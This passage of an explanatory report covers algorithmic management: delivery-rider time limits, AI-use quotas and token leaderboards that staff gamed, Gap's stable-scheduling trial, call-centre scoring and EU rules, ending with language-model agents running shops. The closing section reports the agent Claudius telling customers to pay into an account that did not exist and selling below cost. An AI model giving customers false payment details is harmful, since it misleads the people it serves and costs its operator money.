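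These numbers show that the work was dangerous, but not that shorter limits made it more so, although Sun Ping was sure that shorter limits were the main cause. Each figure covers one city for a few months, and there is no matching figure from before the cuts. The number of orders was also growing quickly, so accidents could have risen even if each delivery was no riskier than before. It would be more useful to compare casualties per million deliveries before and after a known change in the limit. Other counts include different kinds of workers. Sina Online's count of 117 accidents, nine deaths and 134 injuries in Shanghai in 2017 includes parcel couriers.

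In 2017, well before *Renwu* covered the problem, the governments of Shanghai and Nanjing called in the delivery companies over the rise in accidents, The Nation reported. Jin's time limit still fell from 45 minutes to 38 the following year.

### Eight more minutes

Almost immediately after the article appeared, Ele.me added a button that let customers say they were willing to wait five or ten minutes longer. Critics objected that this shifted responsibility to customers, and the default time limit did not change. The day after publication, Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexible time, longer limits in bad weather, and a halt to orders in severe weather.

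Eight minutes is a substantial addition to a 38-minute limit, but it may not have been entirely new. In an article published by Progressive International (2020), a rider recalled that Meituan had once allowed seven minutes' grace, so food due in 30 minutes counted as on time at 37. Riders would have gained less if the eight minutes replaced any such allowance instead of adding to it.

Extra delivery time doesn't necessarily make riders slow down. A rider paid by the order can use eight spare minutes to fit in another delivery, and the dispatch system can assign him another order to fill that time.

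### The instruction to use a moderate standard

In July 2021 seven Chinese government bodies, led by the State Administration for Market Regulation, told food delivery platforms not to assess riders by the "strictest algorithm". Platforms were instead to set standards such as order numbers and punctuality rates at a middle value, and to relax delivery time limits where appropriate. The instruction gave no formula for the middle value, although the resulting standards depend heavily on which formula is used.

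Suppose five riders make the same trip in 26, 30, 34, 38 and 42 minutes. The strictest standard is the fastest time, 26 minutes. The average and the median (the middle time in order) are both 34. Now suppose that every rider who is over the limit speeds up just enough to meet it, and that the platform recalculates the limit from the new times:

| Limit based on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
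|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest time | 26.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Average time | 34.0 | 31.6 | 30.2 | 29.3 | 28.6 |
| Median time | 34.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |

The average starts out moderate but falls towards 26 minutes, because each round shortens the slowest times. A platform could therefore follow the instruction by using the average and still end up close to the strictest standard. The median stays the same only if riders aim to arrive exactly on the limit. If they aim to be two minutes early to be safe, the median also falls by two minutes each round.

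Using the median of riders' recent times to set the delivery limit doesn't correct for illegal riding. If most riders run red lights, the median reflects the time they save by doing so. To stop illegal riding from shortening the limit, a platform would have to calculate part of it from something other than recent times, such as how long the legal route takes at the legal speed.

Meituan moved some way towards this in September 2021, when it published an outline of its method. It said its software estimates the delivery time with a model, then makes three more estimates to protect riders, based on factors such as distance and the stages of a delivery. It uses the longest of the four. The protective estimates can stop the limit from falling if they stay fixed, but if Meituan updates them from the same delivery records, they will fall too, though later. Meituan has also replaced the single arrival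 time shown to customers with a range, to give riders a buffer.

There is little evidence of what changed for riders on the road. Wen (2022), reporting for the newspaper *Legal Daily*, followed a Beijing rider at lunchtime in November 2022, more than a year after the instruction. The rider had 50 minutes to collect and deliver four orders. Collecting them took 12 minutes, including four spent waiting for one restaurant to pack the food. He ran two red lights, rode against traffic three times and repeatedly exceeded 50 km/h, and delivered the last order just in time. He said that a late order could cost him more than he earned from it. One rider's experience can't show whether time limits had become longer on average, but his deadline and the penalty for lateness still gave him an incentive to ride dangerously.

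### The price war of 2025

In February 2025 the online retailer JD.com entered the market. It waived commission for restaurants for a period and promised its full-time riders social insurance. Meituan and Alibaba responded with their own subsidies, and by the summer the three companies were paying for so much of each order that some customers got drinks almost free. Regulators called the companies in and asked them to compete more rationally.

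The companies competed mainly on price in this round, but cheap meals can make riders late even if delivery time limits stay the same. *Renwu* reported that orders surged during a storm in Hunan, leaving every rider at one station with more than ten at once. One rider worked until two in the morning, but his monthly pay fell because so many of his deliveries were late. Subsidies could overload riders in the same way unless platforms recruited them as quickly as they attracted customers.

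Meituan had meanwhile promised to replace fines for late deliveries with points by the end of 2025. This removes the worst case, in which a rider works for nothing or at a loss. How much it reduces the pressure on riders depends on what the points are worth. If bonuses or better orders depend on points, a late delivery still costs the rider money, as it did for the gig rider with four late orders to spare.

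### Did competition set the pace?

Some direct evidence suggests that rivalry pushed the platforms to go faster. Li Lei, whose job at Meituan was to win business from restaurants, told *Renwu* that restaurants cared most about how quickly riders arrived, and might switch to another delivery station or end the relationship if riders were too slow. Ele.me riders told *Renwu* that the company had cut the time allowed for answering a random uniform check from 15 minutes to five, which was Meituan's limit. Customers also adapted to faster delivery. One in Shanghai used to watch a 45-minute television episode while he waited, but had grown so used to 26-minute deliveries that he rang the rider five times when an order took more than 30 minutes.

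But even a platform without a rival would have had reasons to speed up deliveries. In 2017 Meituan's engineers reported that better software let four riders do the work of five. In the third quarter of 2019, the company's cost per order was 0.12 yuan lower than a year earlier, while its revenue per order had risen by a third as much.

Deliveries can get faster without putting more pressure on riders. Liang and colleagues report that Meituan's average delivery time has fallen by 21% since it introduced its current dispatch system in 2019, while the distance travelled per order has fallen by 24%. Much of the time saved may therefore have come from better routes. The period includes the 2021 instruction, but the figures describe actual deliveries, not time limits. If Meituan relaxed its limits over the same years, riders had more time to spare even though the food arrived sooner.

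Public criticism is the cause most clearly linked to a change, since Meituan announced its eight-minute allowance the day after the article appeared. The later changes are harder to attribute because the criticism, the 2021 instruction and the companies' wish to avoid stricter rules all favoured the same changes. The effects of competition and cost-cutting would be easier to separate. Researchers could compare the time limits for a three-kilometre delivery in cities where Ele.me was strong with those in cities where Meituan had little competition, but they would need the platforms' own records.

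## Quotas for using AI at work

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese medical-device company that set its office staff a quota for using AI. Unlike the outsiders who study delivery platforms, the researchers had access to internal records, including the text and time of every query that about 5,000 employees sent to the company's AI assistant. They could therefore see both whether employees met the quota and how they did so.

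### Two hundred queries a month

The company, which the study calls MedTech Corp to protect its identity, employs around 9,000 people in 46 branches. On 1 March 2025 it opened the assistant to everyone outside production, including sales, research and administrative staff. The assistant could search technical documents, customer records and regulatory files that had been stored in separate systems. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about ten minutes instead of 40 to 60.

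By the end of March, only 14.8% of employees had sent the AI tool even one query. The chief executive's office then ordered all 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month, which is nine or ten every working day. Employees who missed the quota once got a warning, and those who missed it repeatedly faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

In April, 31.2% of employees used the assistant for the first time. By the end of June, 59.1% had tried it, so about two-fifths had never sent a query despite the threat of a fine. The study doesn't report how many people paid one.

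Those who did use the assistant tracked their query counts closely. In a typical month under the quota, 12% of active users sent exactly 200 queries, and only 5% sent more than 220. They also sent many of their queries late in the month. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, and each of the last few days for 7% to 8%. For someone who sent exactly 200, that means a rise from about six queries a day to about 15.

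### What people asked

Gong and colleagues used a language model to label each query as clearly work-related, loosely work-related, or personal and off-task. They gave the model the employee's job and department but not the date or the quota in force, so it could not favour one period over another. Its labels agreed closely with those of three human readers on a sample of 1,000 queries. The researchers also counted a query as repeated if the same person had already sent identical text that month.

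Under the 200-query quota, 31% of queries were repeated or off-task. The study's examples of off-task queries include a request for a groom's speech and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish.

The 31% could overstate or understate gaming. Some people repeat a question hoping for a better answer, and some would have asked about the fish anyway. But changing one word got round the check for repeats, and the model classified even a single term from an employee's field as clearly work-related. Someone who typed the names of 200 different products would therefore not have been counted as gaming the quota.

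### Halving the quota

After three months, branches reported that staff found the quota of 200 queries difficult and time-consuming. Headquarters cut it to 100 in July 2025 without looking at what people were asking. It announced the cut in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches treated the memo as a guideline and waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July, eight more by December, and 15 kept the old quota all year.

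This confusion gave the researchers a comparison group, so they could use *difference-in-differences*, a simpler relative of the method in the study of Amazon's robots. It takes the change in the branches that switched and subtracts the change over the same period in those that didn't, as in this calculation with invented figures for average monthly queries:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
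| Branches that switched to 100 | 110 | 75 | −35 |
| Branches that stayed at 200 | 90 | 84 | −6 |
| Estimated effect of switching | | | −29 |

The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount if neither had switched. They can start at different levels, because the subtraction removes any constant gap between them.

Because branches switched in different months, Gong and colleagues made the comparison with a regression:

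*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β × *LowerTarget*ⱼₜ + εᵢⱼₜ

*Y* is the number of queries from employee *i* in branch *j* in month *t*. The term αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between employees, and λₜ for anything that affected the whole firm that month. *LowerTarget* is 1 if the branch was using the 100-query quota and 0 if not, and ε is the remaining variation. The effect of the lower quota is β, which the researchers estimated for each kind of query:

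| Queries per employee per month | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Work-related and not repeated | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |

Total queries fell by 30%, and about 90% of the fall was in repeated or off-task queries. Queries with the highest relevance score rose by 11.5 per employee per month. These concerned a specific daily task and a particular customer, dataset or constraint.

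A lower quota can reduce the number of questions employees invent without giving them a reason to drop useful ones. An employee with 80 useful questions a month has to invent 120 more to meet a quota of 200, but only 20 to meet a quota of 100. A colleague with 130 useful questions has to invent 70 under the higher quota and none under the lower one. But the firm doesn't know how many useful questions each person has, so a single quota for everyone is likely to be too high for some employees.

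People kept aiming for the quota. Under the lower quota, 11% of active users sent exactly 100 queries, and 18% of all queries were still repeated or off-task. However, a quarter of active users exceeded the quota by more than 10%, compared with 5% before.

The small average change in work-related queries also combines two larger, opposite changes. Employees who had sent between 180 and 220 queries in at least one month under the old quota cut their repeated or off-task queries by 39 a month and their work-related ones by 20. Everyone else sent 14 more work-related queries. The 20 that the first group stopped sending may have included useful questions, or they may have been filler that looked like work. Gong and colleagues can't tell which, because they don't know whether anyone used the answers.

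### How strong is the evidence?

Headquarters did not choose at random which branches would switch first, and a branch that acts quickly on a memo may be better run in other ways too. From March to June, employees in the branches that later switched averaged 88 queries a month, against 67 in the others. Chance could explain that gap, but with 42 branches, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance.

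Several checks support the main result. The two groups followed similar trends before the switch. The cluster of people near 200 moved to 100 only when their own branch switched. When the researchers shuffled the switching dates between branches 1,000 times, the estimated effects centred on zero, and the real estimates lay far out in the tails of that distribution.

The fall in total queries is therefore hard to dismiss, but the estimate that 90% of it came from repeated or off-task queries is less certain. When the researchers allowed each branch its own trend over time, that share dropped to 73%, and work-related queries fell by 8.7 a month.

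Sales staff were the only employees whose individual results the researchers could see. Their monthly sales rose by 7% after the quota fell. The data cover just over 500 people in eight branches. Because the quota changed for a whole branch at once, the small number of branches limits the evidence more than the number of people does. The confidence interval runs from about 1% to 15%, though leaving out any one branch gives a similar estimate.

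The multitask problem seems to explain only part of the 7% rise in sales, because sending fewer filler queries frees up little time for selling. Sales staff sent about 28 fewer repeated or off-task queries a month, which would take less than two and a half hours even at five minutes each. Elsewhere in the study, each such query is associated with 0.025% lower sales, so 28 fewer would correspond to a rise of about 0.7%, a tenth of the estimate.

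The rest could come from better use of the assistant, less rushing at the end of the month, or something else about the branches that switched. The result is still good evidence that more AI use doesn't necessarily mean better work, but other firms shouldn't expect a 7% rise in sales.

### Why employers set quotas

Employers who set quotas usually say staff are slow to adopt AI tools. A Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times gives several examples. Shopify, an e-commerce company, made AI use a "baseline expectation" and part of performance reviews. Microsoft required its developers to use AI and made usage a core measure in appraisals. Accenture, a consultancy, tied senior staff's chances of promotion to their use of its AI tools.

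Gong and colleagues' findings support the premise. An AI assistant could save a salesperson at least half an hour on a routine task, but only 14.8% of employees used it in its first month. Within a month after the quota began, the share who had ever used it rose to 46%.

The quota applied to every branch at once, so that increase comes only from comparing the periods before and after it. Some people would have tried a month-old tool in April anyway. The jump is large enough that the quota was probably the main cause, but a first query doesn't show that someone has found a lasting use for the assistant.

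The study also doesn't show that the firm needed a quota as high as 200. When branches switched to 100, first use rose again briefly, so the lower quota doesn't seem to have discouraged newcomers. If the aim is just to get people to try a tool, ten queries a month might be enough and would produce much less filler, but the firm never tested a quota that low.

Some employers use a crude count only for a limited time. The British law firm Shoosmiths offered its staff a £1 million bonus if together they sent a million prompts to Microsoft's Copilot in a year. Its 1,200 staff reached the total four months early, averaging about 100 prompts each per month if the partners' prompts didn't count. Its chief executive said that the firm had just wanted people to use the technology and was "less concerned about what they did with it". The next bonus depends on training accreditations, which are also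 a proxy but are harder to inflate than a prompt count, which staff can raise by typing nonsense.

### Token counts at Amazon and Meta

Technology firms have often counted tokens instead of queries. A token is a unit of text of about four characters, and a prompt of one or two sentences uses about 30, according to Fortune (2026). AI suppliers increasingly bill by the token, so the count is already on the invoice. But an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps without further instructions, can keep using tokens long after its user has stopped work. Workers call running up their token count "tokenmaxxing".

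Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and early in 2026 it began tracking token use on internal leaderboards. By May, some staff were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building agents, to automate unnecessary tasks and raise their token counts, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Officially, the counts did not affect performance reviews, but one employee said, "Managers are looking at it." The claims of waste in Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) come from employees describing their colleagues, so they can show that gaming happened but not how common it was.

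Amazon soon withdrew its ranking, KiroRank. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that he said people had built the ranking with good intentions but it had created extra costs. Amazon described the ranking as an informal employee project, according to Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*, and individual teams may still measure their own AI use.

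An employee also built the best-known ranking at Meta, "Claudeonomics", named after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered more than 85,000 staff and gave titles such as "Token Legend" to people in its top 250. The ranking was taken down in April 2026, two days after news of it broke. Engineers at Meta told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that many developers were running an agent that used huge numbers of tokens for little result, and that overuse of AI had caused outages.

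Leader boards can produce more waste than quotas because they have no stopping point. At the medical-device company, hardly anyone went far beyond 200 queries, since they had nothing to gain. Meta's top user consumed about 281 billion tokens in 30 days, according to figures in Huxiu's *当 Token 成为绩效，员工被赶进了新赛马场* (2026), a Chinese commentary. That is an average of more than 100,000 a second. At $5 per million tokens it would cost $1.4 million, though Meta has not disclosed what it paid. The figures don't show how much of that usage was useful work.

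Meta had encouraged the competition by telling staff in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would count in their reviews. Digital Trends reports that employees could also receive labels such as "AI Native". In September 2026, Meta told engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*). Meta calls this a clarification and says it has always judged people on their contributions and never used the labels in reviews.

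By then Meta had little reason to push for more use. AI agents were helping with 93% of its code changes, according to the same memo, described in Long Yue's *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准*. When nearly everyone uses a tool, a measure of adoption can hardly distinguish between engineers. Meta had also begun to ration AI use a few months after the ranking closed, according to UNN's *Meta is imposing its new AI agent on employees*.

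Amazon now tracks "normalized deployments", which The Decoder describes as useful AI-generated code. This measure is closer to the goal than token counts are, but an engineer might still raise it by splitting one change into two, unless the normalisation accounts for this. Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing' to look productive* reports that the guidelines say AI use is not the goal, but Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026) reports that the metrics still matter.

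### A lawsuit over layoffs

In May 2026 Meta told nearly 8,000 employees, about a tenth of its workforce, that they would lose their jobs. On 13 July, 26 of them sued in a federal court in California, in *Does 1-26 v. Meta Platforms Inc.* (Starr, 2026, *Meta Layoff Suit Serves As Early Test Of AI Bias Claims*). The plaintiffs allege that Meta used AI systems to score and rank staff for dismissal, partly on their token use. They argue in the complaint that people on medical or family leave can't accumulate tokens (Mint, *Meta Workers Accuse It of Using AI to Conduct Discriminatory Layoffs*).

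Invented figures can illustrate the alleged flaw. If two engineers each use ten million tokens per month worked, but one is on leave for three months of a six-month period, their totals will be 60 million and 30 million. Dividing by months worked would make their figures equal, but it would not help people whose disabilities slow their work, whom the complaint also covers.

Meta says that people, not AI, made the layoff decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta used AI to target workers with medical conditions for layoffs* (2026). As with the doctors who signed NaviHealth's denials, that claim could be true even if a score influenced which names those people saw.

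On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs while the workers pursue their claims in private arbitration. NDTV's *Meta Can Fire Staff Who Sued It For AI Discrimination* reports that he found the workers' job losses did not amount to the irreparable harm that an emergency order requires. According to Outlook Business' *Meta To Proceed With Layoffs Despite AI Bias Claims*, he did not decide whether the claims were true and said he might reconsider if the parties brought evidence on "whether and how AI was used".

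## Field experiments that gave workers' interests a place in the system

The American clothing chain Gap let researchers randomly choose which of its stores would give staff steadier hours, and sales in those stores went up. The trial is better evidence of what it costs an employer to take workers' interests into account than the Chinese medical-device company's halving of its quota, because that company didn't choose the branches at random.

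### How scheduling software sets a store's hours

Scheduling software is designed to have enough staff in a shop when customers come and as few as possible when they don't. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual steps. A retailer's finance department starts with a store's sales or customer traffic from the same week of the previous year, then adjusts for the weather and business trends. A formula converts the expected sales into a budget of staff hours. The software assigns those hours to full-time staff first and divides the rest among part-timers according to their availability, so there are usually many part-timers with a few hours each.

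The aim is to hold down labour cost as a share of sales. By one estimate, labour makes up 85% of the costs a store can control. At Gap, if a store went over its hours, the whole district got an email with the store's name highlighted in red.

Schedules built this way change from week to week, and American shop workers typically get three to seven days' notice. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* calls the practice just-in-time scheduling and notes that it disproportionately affects women of colour. The software also treats workers as interchangeable, counting an hour from a new recruit the same as an hour from someone who knows where everything is. It doesn't record when customers leave because nobody could find their size.

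Suppose a store sells $50,000 of clothes a week with 400 staff hours at $12.50 each, and keeps 40% of sales after paying for the goods. Head office cuts the hours by 5%, and poorer service loses the store 2% of its sales:

| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 400 | 380 |
| Labour cost | $5,000 | $4,750 |
| Sales | $50,000 | $49,000 |
| Labour cost as a share of sales | 10.0% | 9.7% |
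| Profit after goods and labour | $15,000 | $14,850 |

The proxy improves while profit falls, and the loss carries over into the next year's budget. If the formula allows one staff hour for every $125 of expected sales, a forecast based on $49,000 produces 392 hours instead of 400, even without a new cut. Williams and colleagues describe this loop, in which low staffing reduces sales and the reduced sales become the basis for the next year's staffing.

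### The experiment in 28 Gap stores

After a pretest in three San Francisco stores, Gap made two changes in all its American stores in October 2015. Managers had to publish schedules two weeks ahead, and they could no longer use on-call shifts, which they had been able to cancel a few hours before the start. Because every store made these changes, the experiment could not measure their effect. It tested five further practices:

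- Staff could swap shifts through a phone app without going through a manager.
- Managers set standard start and end times for shifts.
- They tried to give each person the same days and times every week.
- They offered a core group of part-timers a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week.
- Gap paid for extra staff at 13 stores where sales data suggested that the shop floor was short-handed at particular times.

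The trial ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago, 19 with the new practices and nine without. The researchers randomly assigned 25 of the stores after their managers had agreed to take part. The other three were the pretest stores, which stayed in the group with the new practices.

Schedules became only slightly steadier. At the peak of the programme, a part-timer's shifts had a 66% chance of falling at the same time of day, compared with 62% in the comparison stores. Managers and staff changed the start or end of 41% of shifts by at least 15 minutes in weeks when the practices were in force, compared with 46% in other weeks.

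The effect on business was larger. Williams and colleagues reported in 2018 that median sales rose by 7% and sales per hour of labour by 5%, and they estimated the extra revenue at $2.9 million over 35 weeks. *Doing Well by Doing Good*, the peer-reviewed analysis by Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022), reports a similar productivity gain of 5.1% but a smaller increase in sales of 3.3%. It includes every store assigned to the programme, however fully the manager carried it out. The two sales figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the lower one is safer to rely on and would roughly halve the estimated extra revenue.

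Even 3.3% is a lot in an industry where, according to Williams and colleagues, companies often work hard for 1% or 2%. The extra staff probably account for only part of it. They cost about $31,200, enough for 2,600 hours at an assumed wage of $12 an hour. At the stores' average of $125 in sales per staff hour, those hours would bring in $325,000. The true figure may be higher, because the hours were added when the stores most needed people. Since the stores adopted the practices as a package, we can't tell from the trial how much each one contributed.

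Experienced staff seem to have been part of the reason stores performed better. Overall turnover didn't change, but fewer long-serving employees left. Managers also told the researchers that people with regular shifts knew the stock better and arrived on time more often, in some cases because they now caught the same bus every day. Kesavan and colleagues conclude that performance improved because staff put in more effort and found it easier to work their scheduled hours.

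About half the part-timers wanted more hours, but the productivity gain came partly from a 1.8% fall in labour. In the second quarter of 2016, staff in stores with the new practices averaged 18.3 hours a week, compared with 19.9 in the comparison stores. The soft guarantee did help the 77 people who received it, whose share of weeks with at least 20 scheduled hours rose from 56% to 70%.

### Why the labour-cost measure missed the gain

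Stable schedules improved the very ratio that retailers watch. If sales rise by 3.3% and labour falls by 1.8%, a labour cost of 10% of sales drops to about 9.5%, assuming hourly pay stays the same. So the proxy was less to blame than the way the software pursued it. With *h* for staff hours, *w* for the hourly wage and *S* for sales,

labour cost share = (*w* × *h*) / *S*

The software takes *S* from a forecast and treats it as fixed, so it can improve the ratio only by using fewer hours. At Gap, *S* also depended on who worked those hours and how regular their shifts were. Past records were unlikely to reveal this, because nearly all the schedules in them were unstable. Detecting the effect required changing the schedules in some stores and comparing the results.

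Store managers had noticed several of the problems anyway. One said that writing a stable schedule took her an hour and a half, down from three or four hours. Another said that scheduling a large store now took four hours instead of three days. Nobody at headquarters tracked this time, and early in the study some staff there dismissed managers' complaints as "emotional scheduling", a phrase that software vendors also used.

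Changing the formula would have left much of the problem unsolved. Week-to-week changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in a store's paid hours. Managers blamed a lot of the rest on headquarters, which changed promotions and deliveries after they had published their schedules. One store expected 250 boxes and received 11. Another used 70 hours to prepare for an executive visit that never happened.

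### What Gap kept

When the study ended, Gap cut the notice period for schedules from two weeks to ten days, although managers had published nearly 90% of them on time. By late 2017 it had moved towards offering existing staff extra hours before hiring new people. But the company had not committed to stable scheduling when the results came out in 2018, according to HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds*.

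Williams and colleagues don't give Gap's reasons, but their report suggests two obstacles. First, Gap's software kept producing schedules in the old way throughout the trial, and managers usually overrode some or all of them by hand. Adopting the practices across the chain might have meant upgrading or replacing the software. Second, the trial was a human resources project, with no authority over the marketing and supply departments whose late changes disrupted the schedules.

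Some American cities and states, including Seattle and Oregon, have passed laws that require advance notice of work schedules and extra pay for late changes. This "predictability pay" puts a price on unstable schedules that scheduling software can include in its calculations, even if it cannot estimate lost sales.

### Consultation in three German firms

Researchers and managers developed the practices tested in Gap's trial, though sales staff later discussed them in focus groups. In an OECD experiment, Milanez (2025) examined whether workers and managers could agree on the design of a system. The experiment, reported in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, used a simulated algorithmic management system in three German manufacturing firms. Changing its settings altered both the firm's productivity and the quality of workers' jobs. Workers, managers and representatives from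 works councils (bodies that employees elect to represent them) then discussed which design to adopt.

These discussions could lead to an agreed design that participants thought kept the productivity gains and improved the jobs. This was a laboratory exercise, so no factory ran the agreed system and nobody measured its output. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites the experiment as finding that consultation preserved productivity gains, a stronger claim than the experiment's design supports. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

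Germany may also be an unusually favourable place for such a test. Its works councils have legal rights over the introduction of AI, and a 2021 law allows them to bring in outside technical experts. Consultation elsewhere can be much weaker. In the OECD's survey of managers, 63% of firms said they consulted workers about these tools, but TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, says they mostly consulted managers.

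### When software scores every call

When workers have little say, employers can record them constantly, as some British call centres do. For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 call-centre workers in November 2025. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% reported constant voice recording. This typically includes sentiment analysis, in which software estimates the feelings expressed in a conversation.

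Supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls. Software can analyse all of them, so a worker's score no longer depends on which calls the supervisor happened to hear, and shared training needs are easier to spot. But analysing more calls doesn't correct a bias in the scoring. If the software marks down a particular accent by three points, the average for a worker with that accent will be three points too low however many calls it covers.

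Union representatives at eight call centres feared that this was happening to people with certain accents and to neurodiverse staff. Managers and software suppliers typically replied that the tools analyse only the technical content of a call. Pannini and Benassi's evidence doesn't show who is right. Some workers' scores had dropped without explanation, and because they couldn't see the criteria, they didn't know what to change.

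The representatives said these measures could change the variable part of pay by up to 40%. For someone who earns £2,000 a month, including £300 of variable pay, that would be up to £120, or 6% of total pay.

In some call centres, workers could ask a manager to review a low score. Workers appeared to feel less negative about the software where challenging a score was easier and a manager could correct it. This finding comes from the interviews with union representatives, not from the survey, and workplaces that allow challenges may also treat their staff better in other ways. Reviews are also a limited check on the software, because workers have no reason to challenge a score that is too high and many managers seemed to understand little about how the scoring worked.

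Scoring may also do harm that a manager's review doesn't remove. TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024) reports an experiment in which about 1,000 online gig workers wrote advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to be guided and evaluated by either an algorithm or a person, then asked the workers to advise others doing the same task. Those under the algorithm offered about 20% less advice, and its quality was lower. Their slogans were about as good, so a firm that measured only the slogans would have missed this effect.

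In a further study, participants read descriptions of workplaces where a human manager was in charge. They were less willing to help others when the manager used algorithms to evaluate performance, but not when the manager used them to plan work. The 20% figure may not carry over to a call centre, because gig workers who will never meet have less reason to help each other than colleagues do. However, the researchers found a similar pattern in a survey of transport and logistics workers, and it was weaker where workers regularly spent time together.

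### The AI Act and the proposed Quality Jobs Act

The United Kingdom has no law specifically about AI. The European Union's AI Act classes certain systems used in employment as high-risk and requires transparency and human oversight. According to Pannini and Benassi, the oversight duty will apply to algorithmic management from December 2027.

The Act covers only software that meets its definition of AI. A simple formula that cuts a worker's shifts after a low score could fall outside it. The Platform Work Directive doesn't depend on that definition, but it applies only to platforms. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a general right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that an employer can obey the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules.

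The European Commission plans to fill some of these gaps with a Quality Jobs Act. It consulted unions and employers' organisations for a second time between July and September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted*, the consultation covered five areas, including workplace safety and subcontracting, and its proposals on algorithmic management focused on making automated decisions transparent and limiting excessive monitoring. In the summer the Commission had still not decided whether to include an explicit right to contest an algorithm's decision, according to Money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii*.

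At the end of November, the commissioner in charge, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped that the Commission would adopt its proposal in early December. Adoption would only begin the legislative process, since the European Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on a text. In December 2025 the Parliament passed a resolution calling for stronger protection, but Playtech.ro's *Quality Jobs Act și managerul algoritmic* (2026) notes that the resolution places no obligation on employers.

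Aloisi and De Stefano want the law to require risk assessments before and during a system's use, independent human review, and the suspension of harmful systems. They also want unions to bargain over a system's design, because workers who hear about it shortly before installation can't change much. Pannini and Benassi found this in British call centres, where employers often consulted representatives only after deciding to adopt the software.

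### The case against overregulation

*Algorithmic management isn’t the problem* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that harm comes from what a system optimises and who chooses it. It warns that broad restrictions could block tools that might improve jobs, such as software to reduce accidents or match tasks to people's skills and preferences. CEPS would rather have workers help write the objective function.

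The mathematics is not difficult. A scheduling program could minimise

labour cost + λ × (number of late shift changes)

where λ (lambda) is the price the program puts on each late change. Suppose one schedule costs $5,000 and involves 12 late changes, while another costs $5,050 and involves four. If λ is zero, the program picks the cheaper schedule. At $10 per change, the totals are $5,120 and $5,090, so it picks the steadier one. The choice flips at $6.25. An employer could therefore add workers' interests to the formula, set λ at $5, and get the same schedule as before.

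It therefore matters who sets the weights, and CEPS wants workers' representatives involved in that decision. Some interests are better protected by a fixed limit, such as a minimum rest period between shifts, because the program can't trade it away for a lower cost.

CEPS also calls for explicit obligations on job quality and mandatory testing of how systems affect workers' autonomy, so its position is fairly close to that of Aloisi and De Stefano. Gap's experience gives some support to both. Steadier hours paid for themselves, so a rule requiring them need not burden employers, and a better formula might achieve the same result without a rule. But Gap had not committed to the practices when the results came out, even though it had seen the benefit in its own stores, which is a reason to doubt that employers will choose such formulas unprompted.

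## Language-model agents told to run a business at a profit

Gap's managers could override their scheduling software, and usually did. In a series of experiments since 2025, language-model agents have done the manager's job. They choose products, prices and suppliers, and in two cases they have also chosen staff, while people do the physical work the agents request.

Each of these systems is built on a *language model*, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to produce more text. A model can only write, so developers turn it into an *agent* by connecting it to tools, which are software that carries out the model's written commands, such as to send an email, change a price or place an order. The model receives the result as text and writes its next command, and this cycle can repeat thousands of times.

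Lyft's engineers gave their matching software a formula to maximise, whereas a language-model agent running a shop gets a written instruction. How the agent acts on that instruction depends partly on its earlier training, which may have rewarded something other than profit.

### A shop in Anthropic's lunchroom

In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop had a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* quotes the agent's instruction: "Your task is to generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products". The agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

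The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, set prices, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging service. It could also email Andon Labs, which charged by the hour to restock the shelves and posed as the wholesalers.

Claudius lost money, and its largest loss came from tungsten cubes, which one employee had requested as a joke and others then wanted. It quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and sold them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

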